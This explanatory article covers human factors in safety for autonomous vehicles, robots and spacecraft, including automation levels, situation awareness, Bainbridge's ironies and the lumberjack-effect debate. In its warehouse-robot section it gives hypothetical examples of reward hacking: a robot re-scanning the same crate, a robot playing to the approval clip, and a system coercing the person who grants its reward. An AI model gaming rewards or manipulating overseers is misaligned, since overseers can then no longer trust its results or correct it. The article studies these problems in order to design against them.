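# Human factors design guidelines for safer AI in autonomous vehicles, robots and spacecraft

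## Why does the safety of an autonomous machine depend on people?

An autonomous machine system is a physical machine, such as a car, a robot or a spacecraft, that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts with little or no moment-to-moment human control. Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines. Engineers use its findings to build machines that suit the people around them. Much of the older evidence comes from aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, and researchers have since extended the work to cars and robots.

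Even a machine with no driver has people around it. A supervisor watches it and steps in when it goes wrong, as a driver does with a car that steers itself on a motorway. A passenger rides in it without operating it. A bystander, such as a pedestrian at a crossing, has to deal with it without training or choice. A maintainer repairs it, cleans its sensors and loads its software.

The term "remote operator" covers two different jobs. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body's standard vocabulary for automated driving, distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person advises a vehicle that is driving itself, from remote driving, in which the person steers or brakes in real time. In one of its examples of assistance, a driverless car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote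 assistant looks through the car's cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag and tells the car to go on. If the assistant has misidentified the object, the car acts on that mistake.

### Driving levels, and where they stop

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by who does which part of the driving. At Level 0 the person does all of it. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 (partial automation) it does both, and the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 system (conditional automation) drives without supervision in set conditions but can signal the person in the driver's seat to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. Levels 4 and 5 need nobody to take over, and only Level 5 works without limits on conditions.

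These levels describe the role that designers intend for the person. A driver who stops watching an engaged Level 1 system still counts as the driver. At Level 3 the person need not watch the road but must stay receptive, as someone who isn't thinking about a fire alarm still notices when it rings. Human factors research tries to find out whether a real person can carry out the duty to watch or respond that a level assigns, for example after two hours on an empty motorway.

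In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE scheme. They found a mismatch between the clarity it provides and what those groups understand. They also concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise, and SAE's remains the prevalent one.

The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions for which engineers built a system, such as roads, speeds, weather, time of day and tasks. It can be as narrow as one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Drivers can have trouble telling where the domain ends. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. It handles a short faded stretch by using its map and the vehicle ahead, but asks the driver to take over on a longer one. The driver sees worn paint both times and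 has no obvious way to tell which stretch will lead to a request.

A machine that cannot continue needs to reach a safe state. For road vehicles, this minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state intended to lower the chance of a crash, such as being parked on the shoulder or stopped in lane. Robots and spacecraft cannot always stop, so they need a broader definition that includes any stable, safer state. Level 4 and 5 vehicles reach this condition by themselves. Some Level 3 vehicles can do so in some circumstances, but Level 3 does not guarantee it, so the person remains the fallback.

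In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules still allow features that need a human fallback. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vendor AUTOCRYPT, such a feature must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to what the rules call a "mitigated risk condition", a term similar to SAE's.

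### How people lose track of a machine

A person who has to step in needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on. The usual account comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, who divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a driver sees brake lights, realises that the lorry ahead is stopping for a queue, and expects to hit it within a few seconds unless the car slows. Losing any one of the three can be enough to cause the crash. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies across several fields in which situation awareness predicted performance. The same three levels apply to a person's grasp of the AI itself, which is called AI awareness.

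*Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists ways awareness can fail, including when it is late, lost, inaccurate, incomplete or excessive. Designers can't always solve the problem by showing more information, because too much adds to mental load and fatigue.

Three further terms describe common ways in which people and automation fail together.

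Overreliance means trusting a machine beyond what it can do, and so checking it too little. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's partial automation system, Autopilot, in 2016. He wrote afterwards that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. The example is useful because McNeill can hardly have lacked information about the product.

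Automation bias is closely related to overreliance, and Kahn and colleagues' definition of it covers both. Its distinctive feature is that a person making a decision favours the machine's output over other evidence. It causes errors of omission, as when a driver fails to brake for a stopped car because no warning sounded, and errors of commission, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false alert.

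Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which state the automation is in or what it controls. One car can have features at several SAE levels. A driver who thinks the Level 3 traffic-jam feature is on, when only the Level 2 feature is on, may start reading a message while nobody watches the road.

### Bainbridge's argument

When people make mistakes with automation, the cause can be its design and not only their carelessness. *Ironies of Automation*, by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), gives the classic explanation, based on process plants with examples from the flight deck. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, usually the rare and difficult cases. The operator must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

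Taking over from an automated system requires skill at the controls, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and oscillates around the target. An expert who has only watched for months may now control the process like an inexperienced operator. They cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction, and each further correction adds work. A takeover usually happens because something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average at that moment.

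Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also keep a mental picture of its current state, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has to decide on minimal information, and a driver at Level 3 may have only seconds to do so.

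Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Drawing on vigilance experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm is therefore needed, but someone must still notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Good automation can even hide a fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control.

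If a designer installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear how far to trust that judgement if human judgement was too poor for the task in the first place. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

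This five-page argument rests on other people's experiments, and some parts of it transfer better than others. The half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, unlike a busy road, so it should not be used directly as a rule for drivers. The overall pattern has held up well, though. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a study of major airlines that counted 26 accidents from 1972 to 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or work with the automation. She calls the pattern the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over in time. People are therefore badly placed to catch the failures that remain. That doesn't mean automation makes flying or driving more dangerous overall, because a list of accidents leaves out the ones that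 automation prevented.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) raises a different objection from within the field. It applies the same reasoning to human factors engineers, who tend to treat variation in what people do as a liability and to control it with training, procedures, design and more automation. The paper argues that few of these remedies would work if people didn't adjust them to circumstances. Bainbridge had noticed a version of this problem when she pointed out that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. A design that leaves people no room to improvise may prevent them from making the adjustments they were there to make.

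### What learned software adds

The automation Bainbridge described followed rules that people had written. Much of today's AI comes from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large sets of examples. Endsley argues that all of Bainbridge's ironies still apply and that machine learning adds new ones.

Nobody specified the system's behaviour line by line, so there is no list of rules to consult, and even the developers often do not know which features of a scene it is using. People who work with it have to form a mental model, an idea of what it will do and when, from experience. Endsley reports that these models are often wrong and hard to correct.

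Past success also doesn't reliably predict when an autonomous machine will fail. A car that has handled a thousand junctions may still fail when it meets a layout, sensor fault or kind of weather that was missing from its training examples, and neither the developer nor the driver may know in advance which conditions will defeat it. Meanwhile, the driver has learned to relax because the car handled the earlier junctions well. In a study of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported over-reliance. Both can be true, since a driver with less to do can look around more at some moments and stop paying attention at others. But people are bad at telling which state they are in. Across 37 studies, Endsley found very poor correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were.

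A software update can make what a driver has learned about where a car struggles out of date. Kahn and colleagues point out that owners may receive new driving features over the air with only written notes and no test. When Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023, the remedy was an update that changed the alerts and how drivers engaged the steering feature, and drivers did not have to read the summary that came with it.

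One of the five ironies, "Artificial intelligence is still not that intelligent", is dated because it relied on the chatbots of early 2023, and AI has improved considerably since. The argument about people does not depend on that irony. If the automation conundrum holds, better software makes failures rarer but leaves the supervisor less ready for each one. Past some point, a designer may do better to eliminate the supervising job, as Level 4 does, than to support it. Safety then depends instead on remote staff, maintainers and anyone in the street.

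### What a designer can change

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, an article based on an interview with Endsley, reports that investigators attributed both crashes to a new system that automatically pushed the nose down if the aircraft risked stalling. The pilots lacked adequate training in switching it off when it activated in error. The system was conventional software, but the case involves everything a designer has to work with: what the machine and the crew each do, what the crew knows about the machine, and how they can stop it.

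Function allocation means deciding which tasks the person does, which the machine does, and which they share. Endsley recommends leaving people meaningful roles so that they stay engaged and keep their expertise. However, sharing tasks can make performance worse. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer aid did so because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Some researchers have proposed scales for grading how work is divided, but others dispute that the scales help.

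Information and feedback cover what the machine shows about its state, its view of the situation, its next action and its confidence. Endsley favours displays that people can read at a glance while events unfold, because nobody has time to study an explanation at speed. She warns that even a good display does little for someone whose attention is elsewhere, so information and feedback cannot make up for a bad division of work. The names given to machines also tell people what to expect. Endsley discourages the words "intelligent" and "autonomous" because they raise unrealistic expectations, and SAE International lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" among its deprecated terms.

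Means of intervention are the ways a person can correct, take over or stop the machine, and what the machine does when nobody acts. Whether a person can intervene in time depends on how quickly the failure unfolds. Bainbridge reasoned that a person can manage a shutdown if the process can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening, but that a failure that unfolds within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

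## Which AI safety problems can human factors design reduce?

Some accidents happen because the software pursues a badly written goal or learns the wrong thing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted these accidents into five problems, and researchers have used the list widely since. Negative side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns an objective that is right but impractical to check often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift come from the way a machine learns. The paper's remedies are mostly technical, such as changes to how the software learns.

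Karvonen, Heikkilä and Wahlström, of VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland, proposed measures that rely on people for the same five problems in *Safety Challenges of AI in Autonomous Systems* (2019). They presented the measures on a poster and returned to the subject in a conference chapter, *Safety challenges of AI in autonomous systems design* (2020).

A hypothetical warehouse robot can illustrate these problems. It carries crates from the shelves to a packing station and learns its routes by reinforcement learning. It tries different routes and receives a numerical reward for each delivery, with a higher reward for quicker deliveries. Over time, it comes to favour whatever earned the most. Workers called pickers use the same aisles, and one supervisor looks after the warehouse's robots.

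### The five problems and the VTT measures

A negative side effect is harm to something that the objective leaves out. The warehouse robot earns reward only for fast deliveries, so it may learn to save ten seconds by cutting through an aisle where pickers stand on ladders, making them climb down to let it pass. A designer can subtract reward for each ladder the robot disturbs, but Amodei and colleagues point out that listing every such disruption may not be feasible.

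Karvonen and colleagues propose a comprehensive task analysis, a structured study of the work that people and machines do in a place, to check that the AI's goals do not conflict with anyone else's. An analyst who spent a few shifts with the pickers would see the ladders. The poster also recommends explaining enough of the AI's reasoning to users and others nearby, and giving them a safe way to intervene when they notice something wrong. Stopping isn't always safe. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a machine carrying a heavy box, which could do damage if it halted suddenly.

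Task analysis looks like the most dependable of the VTT measures because people do it before the robot runs, when they have time to think. It will still miss conflicts that appear only after the robot changes how the pickers work.

Reward hacking means collecting the reward without doing the job. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its vision. If the warehouse robot's reward depends on a scanner at the packing station, it might learn to carry a crate past the scanner, reverse, and do it again with the same crate. The VTT poster recommends making the AI's reasoning visible, with simplified pictures where they help, and requiring a person's approval before the system receives reward for a new type of action. Approval can work because reward turns a single action into a habit. The training software would withhold the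 reward for the unfamiliar manoeuvre and show a short clip of it to the supervisor, who would refuse approval.

This depends on the software flagging the manoeuvre as new and on the supervisor recognising it as a cheat. A double scan is easy to spot, but a cleaning robot that covers up a mess is harder to catch, and Amodei and colleagues warn that hacks inside larger systems often go undetected. They also worry that putting a person in the reward loop gives the system an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get its reward. That seems unlikely for a machine that learns routes, but a milder version, in which the robot learns to do whatever looks good on the clip, is more plausible.

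Scalable oversight is the problem of getting safe behaviour from an AI system when its designers know what good work is but can rarely check for it properly. To judge a route, the warehouse supervisor would have to walk it and ask every picker whether the robot got in the way, which might take an hour. The robot therefore learns from something easier to measure, such as delivery time, that leaves out part of what matters. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that users monitor the system as supervisors, and that designers define how users should do this and in which scenarios the system should ask a person to take over. In the warehouse, the robot might ask when a load has shifted, when an aisle has stayed blocked for a minute, or whenever a route goes through the ladder aisle.

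A list like this directs the supervisor's attention to where designers expect trouble. It also avoids the long, uneventful watching that Bainbridge thought nobody could sustain. However, Amodei and colleagues originally posed a slightly different problem. They were mostly concerned with training, and with how software can learn a good objective from a few careful evaluations. They suggest, among other things, a system that is shown its reward on only a fraction of its attempts and can request it for those that would teach it most. The two ideas could be combined by using the supervisor's answers in training, a step that the VTT poster leaves out.

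A learning machine also has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. Amodei and colleagues call the problem of doing this without serious harm "safe exploration". A cleaning robot can try new ways to mop, but it must not put a wet mop in a power socket. The warehouse robot might try taking a ramp at full speed with a full load. Karvonen and colleagues want the people who work with such a system to know its capabilities, its limits and how far it may explore. They also recommend simulating exploration and designing ways for people to supervise it.

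The time needed to judge each action limits what supervision can do here. If the robot tries 1,000 variations on its routes in a day and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to judge each one, approvals alone take more than five and a half hours. Amodei and colleagues anticipated that a machine may explore too much for people to check, or too fast for them to judge. The machine would have to distinguish risky actions from safe ones by itself, and it would need something safe to do while it waited for an answer.

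Simulation is the more useful part of the VTT advice on this problem, because a robot can drop any number of simulated crates without hurting anyone. In the real building, it could then explore within bounds that keep any harm small, such as moving only at walking pace and in empty aisles. The pickers would need to know those bounds, but nobody would have to approve each attempt.

Distributional shift means that a machine is used in conditions that differ from those in its training. Suppose the company moves the robot to a cold store, where frost makes the floor slippery and plastic curtains hang across the aisles. Amodei and colleagues stress that a learned system may perform badly there while its confidence stays high, so safety checks that rely on learned software can fail silently. Karvonen and colleagues recommend forms of interaction and supervision that support adaptation to a new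 environment, and they want people to stay aware of the system's limits when the environment changes. The supervisor might receive a notice that nobody has tested the robot on frost, and a staff member might walk beside it for the first week.

A notice can only cover limits that somebody knows about. People can see that a cold store is different, but they wouldn't think to issue a warning about a shinier floor polish, which might also confuse the robot's sensors. For changes that people don't notice, the robot needs a technical way to detect when its surroundings no longer resemble those in its training.

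### AI awareness

Most of these measures need a person who can follow the AI's decisions. *Artificial Intelligence Awareness in Work Environments* (Karvonen, Heikkilä and Wahlström, 2019), presented in August 2018, introduced the concept of AI awareness to describe this. *Key Human Factors Concepts of Artificial Intelligence Awareness* (Karvonen, Heikkilä and Wahlström, 2018) defines it in three stages: a person perceives the AI's current decision, comprehends it, and estimates what the AI will decide in future. These stages follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The warehouse supervisor sees that the robot has turned into aisle 4, understands that it did so because a pallet blocks aisle 6, and expects it to keep using aisle 4 until someone moves the pallet.

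*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of reviews, reports that researchers in many fields treat Endsley's model as foundational. The VTT team therefore started from a well-established idea, but its wide acceptance does not show that extending it to AI decisions helps anyone.

The 2018 poster places AI awareness within automation awareness, which means perceiving, understanding and anticipating the state of the automation, and places both within situation awareness. In the warehouse, the supervisor may know that a lorry has arrived early and that pickers will soon crowd the loading bay, which is situation awareness. Knowing that the robot is in automatic mode and will leave to recharge in ten minutes is automation awareness, and knowing why it chose its route is AI awareness. A supervisor can fully understand why the robot chose aisle 4 and still not know that a fire drill is about to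 fill it with people. Karvonen and colleagues drew the stages of awareness in a circle because they see it as a continuous process, in which what a person already understands shapes what they look for next.

AI may not need a concept separate from automation awareness. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* describes the AI introduced in aviation so far as "just more automation", since the pilot or air traffic controller remains in command. On that view, automation awareness would be enough. A separate concept is useful when a machine is working normally but still makes a bad decision. For example, a status panel can show automatic mode, a full battery and no faults while the robot heads for a wet ramp at full speed. The supervisor also needs to know what the robot based that decision on.

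According to the 2018 poster, AI awareness depends on transparency, communication and appropriate trust. Transparency means that users can see how the AI reached a result, for example through plain explanations, simplified pictures of the algorithm, and the probability attached to a prediction. Communication has to be two-way: the system should convey what it is doing, what it will do next and what it cannot do, and accept instructions in natural forms such as speech and gesture. Trust is appropriate when it matches the system's capabilities, so users need to know what those are, how good and relevant the training data is, and whether the system has learned its skills without bias.

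In *A coffee break with artificial intelligence?*, a blog post for VTT, Karvonen and Helaakoski suggest showing the alternatives the AI had and the grounds for choosing between them. They also suggest assigning harder tasks gradually, so that trust can build in stages, and warn that an oversimplified system can seem more capable than it is. Neither the post nor the poster gives a rule for how much to simplify, which only experiments on displays and trust can determine.

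A good display isn't enough on its own. The 2018 poster lists other influences on AI awareness: training, general knowledge of computers and AI, momentary workload, and how complex the system seems to the user. A supervisor who has an excellent screen but is busy with other tasks may have little idea what the robot is about to do.

### From concept to maintenance

*AI Awareness in Machine System Design* (Heikkilä, Karvonen and Wahlström, 2019) applies the idea to each phase of the V-process, a standard diagram of an engineering project. The left arm of the V runs down from concept through architecture to detailed design. Engineers build the system at the bottom and then work up the right arm, testing the parts and then the whole, until the machine goes into service. The tests on the right check the decisions at the same height on the left. *Artificial Intelligence Awareness* (2019), a three-page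 paper from VTT, also discusses the challenges in each phase of a typical product development workflow.

At the concept stage, Heikkilä and colleagues ask for a broad description of the system, including everyone who may interact with it and how. For the warehouse robot, this would include the supervisor and the pickers, as well as the technician who replaces its sensors, visiting lorry drivers and the night cleaner, without whom the designers may never learn about the floor polish.

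In the architecture stage, the team decides how it will collect and handle data. The poster recommends documenting these procedures so that users can find out how much data was used to train the system and the quality of that data. The later warning about the cold store depends on this documentation, because nobody can tell the supervisor that all the training data came from a dry building unless someone recorded it.

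The team produces the interface during detailed design, implementation and integration. They design ways to display the AI's reasons and try to make communication between people and the machine intuitive.

Verification and validation check that the finished system meets its specification and suits its purpose. For this phase, Heikkilä and colleagues recommend simulator tests with the system's actual users that take account of other tasks those users may have to handle at the same time. A supervisor who catches every request in a quiet room may miss one while signing for a delivery. In their 2019 poster, they described this phase as challenging because standards were only starting to develop.

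Once the machine is in service, its owner has to make sure all users have the skills to operate it. The owner also needs a procedure for managing changes, for example before moving the machine to a new environment.

*Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (2021) also says that human factors work must begin while engineers are developing the concept. It adds that this may not happen because development teams concentrate on the technical parts and may not have enough human factors expertise. Teams may therefore be least prepared at the stage when the VTT process requires the most from them.

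The V-process suits machines that engineers finish before delivery, but some products keep changing afterwards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes how Tesla takes data from cars it has sold, trains new models on it and sends updates to the whole fleet. The procedure for managing changes should therefore cover updates as well as new locations.

### How well the proposal holds up

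The VTT posters report no experiments. The 2018 poster calls for case studies in natural and experimental settings, and the abstract of the 2020 chapter describes the research as theoretical and a first step. VTT's publication database lists six citations for the chapter in Scopus, a large research index, so few researchers seem to have built on it.

Later work at VTT has used other approaches too. Laarni and Väätänen (2023), in *Safety Engineering in Design of Autonomous Public Transportation Systems*, studied driverless trams with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which models how ordinary variation in connected tasks can combine to cause an accident. VTT's *The future of autonomous operations*, a 2025 playbook for industrial customers, describes three "horizons". In the first, AI assists an operator. In the second, the operator supervises machines and steps in when necessary. In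 the third, more than five years away, machines do the work while people provide oversight and set ethical boundaries. The playbook calls for explainable interfaces, training and an "AI-aware culture", but it does not use the three stages of AI awareness or the five problems. It reports no test either, and it is partly an advertisement for VTT's services. The case for the measures therefore rests on reasoning and evidence from related research.

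Approval steps are the measure most likely to disappoint. A supervisor who has approved 200 harmless routes will expect the next one to be harmless too, and approval can become a routine click, which is a form of automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report by Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air defence systems. CSET's summary of the report concludes that an organisation's choices about protocols, training and certification can build in this bias. Efforts to reduce it can succeed, but mishaps remain possible, especially when users are under stress. An approval step probably works best when requests are rare, concern something the person can judge, and leave enough time to judge it. A warehouse could test its approval step by including a bad route among the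 good ones and seeing whether the supervisor refuses it.

Approving rewards and limiting exploration also help only if the machine learns while it operates. Many deployed machines don't, because their developers train the software and freeze it before shipping. The warehouse supervisor would then have no reward to withhold, and the measures would belong at the developer's site, where engineers can examine new behaviour before release. Tesla's cars are an intermediate case because their models change from one update to the next. The driver has no part in releasing these updates, so only whoever releases them can usefully approve new behaviour. Task analysis, defined intervention scenarios and disclosure of limits apply to far more machines because they don't require the machine to learn while it operates.

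A more serious objection comes from two fatal crashes that Raji and Dobbe used to test the categories of Amodei and colleagues. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry after failing to distinguish its white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but did not. In June 2016, Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* presented the five problems to the public as "minor issues today", though important for future systems. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that "they rarely did so".

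Raji and Dobbe place both crashes under safe exploration, because the companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads. They conclude that the primary causes were how people engaged with the safety features, not whether the features worked. Both cars already had versions of what the VTT poster recommends, since a person could intervene in each and Uber also had a form of supervision. The Tesla driver also showed little understanding of the system's limits, and the poster's advice on disclosure might have helped with that. But even if a team adopted every measure on the list, an operator could still look at a phone and a manager could still fail to check.

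*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a related criticism, that AI safety research has focused on technical components and neglected how people use a system in practice. It advises engineers to look for hazards in the whole system, including the organisations around it. Karvonen and colleagues also call for a broader systemic view, but their list starts from five ways AI can fail and gives people a task for each. A designer who follows the list therefore still has to work out whether one supervisor can do all those tasks through a whole shift.

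## How should work be divided between the person and the machine?

A designer can allocate functions by listing everything the person and the machine have to do, comparing how well each would do every item, assigning the items, and then checking that the person's items together make a job someone can do. Kitchen Soap (2013), a blog on software operations, points out that designers usually give little thought to that last step. Researchers have worked on the earlier steps for more than seventy years and still disagree about how well the procedure works.

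### From a list to levels and stages

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were studying air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. In their view, people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago and using judgement. Machines were better at responding fast, applying force precisely, repeating routine work, calculating, and doing many things at once. Under this division, a car on a motorway would hold a steady gap to the lorry ahead for three hours, while the driver would work out why a van in the next lane is wobbling.

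Some of the entries are out of date, since software now recognises many patterns very well. Updating them is hard because comparing people with machines requires data on how people perform each task in the conditions of the new design. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, are critics of this whole line of research. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they quote a 1985 prediction that such data would probably never exist, and they think it has come true.

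Fitts's list also gives each task to one side or the other. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying undersea robots, described ten levels of sharing a decision, which Shneiderman (2020) summarises in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers every option at level 2, a few options at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the person. At level 8 it reports only if the person asks, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

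If the person does nothing, the machine waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. The designer sets a separate level of automation for each stage, because a single number doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. In *What to Automate*, Taylor (2013) uses "type" for the stage that the automation supports and "level" for the division of control between person and machine.

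Parasuraman and colleagues compare allocations first by how each would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. If the result looks bad, the designer changes the level of automation at one stage and checks again.

### One lane change, two allocations

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway and comes up behind a slower lorry. The table shows two ways to divide the work of changing lanes, and in both the driver is responsible for supervising the car.

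| Stage | Driver chooses | Car chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Cameras and radar track nearby vehicles, and the driver checks the mirrors | Cameras and radar track nearby vehicles |
| Analysing it | The car marks gaps that look long enough | The car works out which gaps are long enough |
| Deciding | The driver decides whether to move and presses the indicator | The car decides, announces the move and allows three seconds for a veto |
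| Acting | The car steers into the gap | The car steers into the gap |

In ordinary traffic, letting the car choose is probably better. A driver who is talking to a passenger can miss a gap, but the car is not distracted in this way. The driver also has less to do when the car chooses.

Now suppose that dirt covers the rear radar and a motorcycle is approaching at 160 km/h from 100 metres behind. It gains about 17 metres a second on the car and will reach it in six seconds. Under either design, the car fails to detect the motorcycle and treats the lane as empty. If the car starts the lane change itself, the driver has three seconds to take in the announcement, look in the mirror, see the motorcycle and cancel, whereas a car that waits for the driver to press the indicator stays in its lane, so the driver can look for as long as necessary.

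Letting the driver choose adds some workload, but it keeps the driver aware of the traffic and practiced at judging gaps. Pressing the indicator can still become routine, as approving routes can for the warehouse supervisor.

In an intermediate version, the car suggests a move and waits for the driver's approval. This removes the three-second limit, but the driver then checks the car's suggestion and may not come up with their own.

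### Does more automation make recovery harder?

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested for this kind of trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from less to more automation, counting both higher levels and later stages as "more". They checked whether performance rose or fell with rank using Kendall's tau, which runs from +1, when two rankings agree completely, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

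Performance improved with more automation while the automation worked (+0.51 across 16 studies). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation did worse (−0.34 across nine studies). Situation awareness also fell as automation increased (−0.29 across 11 studies). Workload tended to fall too, though the studies disagreed on this. The researchers call the pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They found no intermediate level of automation that avoided it.

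Recovery suffered most when the automation went from analysing information to selecting the action. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of that change, the recovery figure was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose their own actions stay more aware of the situation, which favours letting the driver choose the lane change. However, the figure is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured manual recovery.

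Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014), a computer located and identified a target while the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots in this condition responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation. *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, a study of a simulated robotic arm, found the strongest loss of situation awareness of any experiment in Onnasch and colleagues' analysis.

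However, 14 of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the results would hold for experts doing complicated work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they re-examined four studies from nuclear control-room simulators and mostly did not find the trade-off.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power while operators dealt with faults. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the plant, and experts reviewed the 17 most likely cases. They concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. For a 1998 study, they tried to use logs from the plant's automatic devices to calculate how automated each of six realistic scenarios was, but almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula.

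Two studies from 2002 varied how much of a written procedure the computer carried out. In a French simulator, automation made routine work more efficient and did not affect how people handled failures, their awareness or their workload. But most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they did not have to use the computerised procedures. In a Norwegian simulator, licensed crews had better situation awareness with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published that result in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* and advised designers to be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

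Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the Norwegian experiment tested a fault in the plant rather than a failure of the automation. A valve would not close, but the computerised procedures kept working. Automation that keeps working might well make a plant fault easier to manage. In the awareness test, operators had to say which readings mattered, not what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect. The operators themselves reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted.

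The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that some definitions of automation failure are too narrow and others too broad. Automation can work as its designers intended and still do the wrong thing because of misleading sensor data. They later replied to fifteen commentaries on the article, some of which returned to the original dispute.

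If dirt on the radar makes the automation wrong during the lane change, a driver who has left the decision to it is badly placed to notice. But if a tyre bursts on the lorry ahead, the automation still works, and more of it might help.

Most drivers are more like the students than the reactor crews, since they have little training on the system and no colleague or written procedure to rely on. The lumberjack effect therefore seems likely in cars and less certain among trained crews. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, and overestimated their own awareness.

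Displaying the earlier stages well can reduce the trade-off. In a simulated air traffic control task with 192 participants, some people had software that resolved conflicts between aircraft, and others had the same software plus highlighting of the aircraft in conflict. When the software failed to resolve a conflict, people with working highlights noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people without highlights. But when the highlighting failed too, people who had been given highlights were more likely to miss the problem than people who had never had them.

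### Objections to dividing up tasks

In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods disputed an assumption behind the lists and the levels, that a machine can take over one task from a person and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They argued that automation changes the remaining work and creates new tasks. When a car steers itself through a lane change, for example, the driver has to learn which gaps it accepts, notice whether it has detected a motorcycle, and know how to cancel. Kitchen Soap adds that the automated part sets the pace, so the person has to keep up with it.

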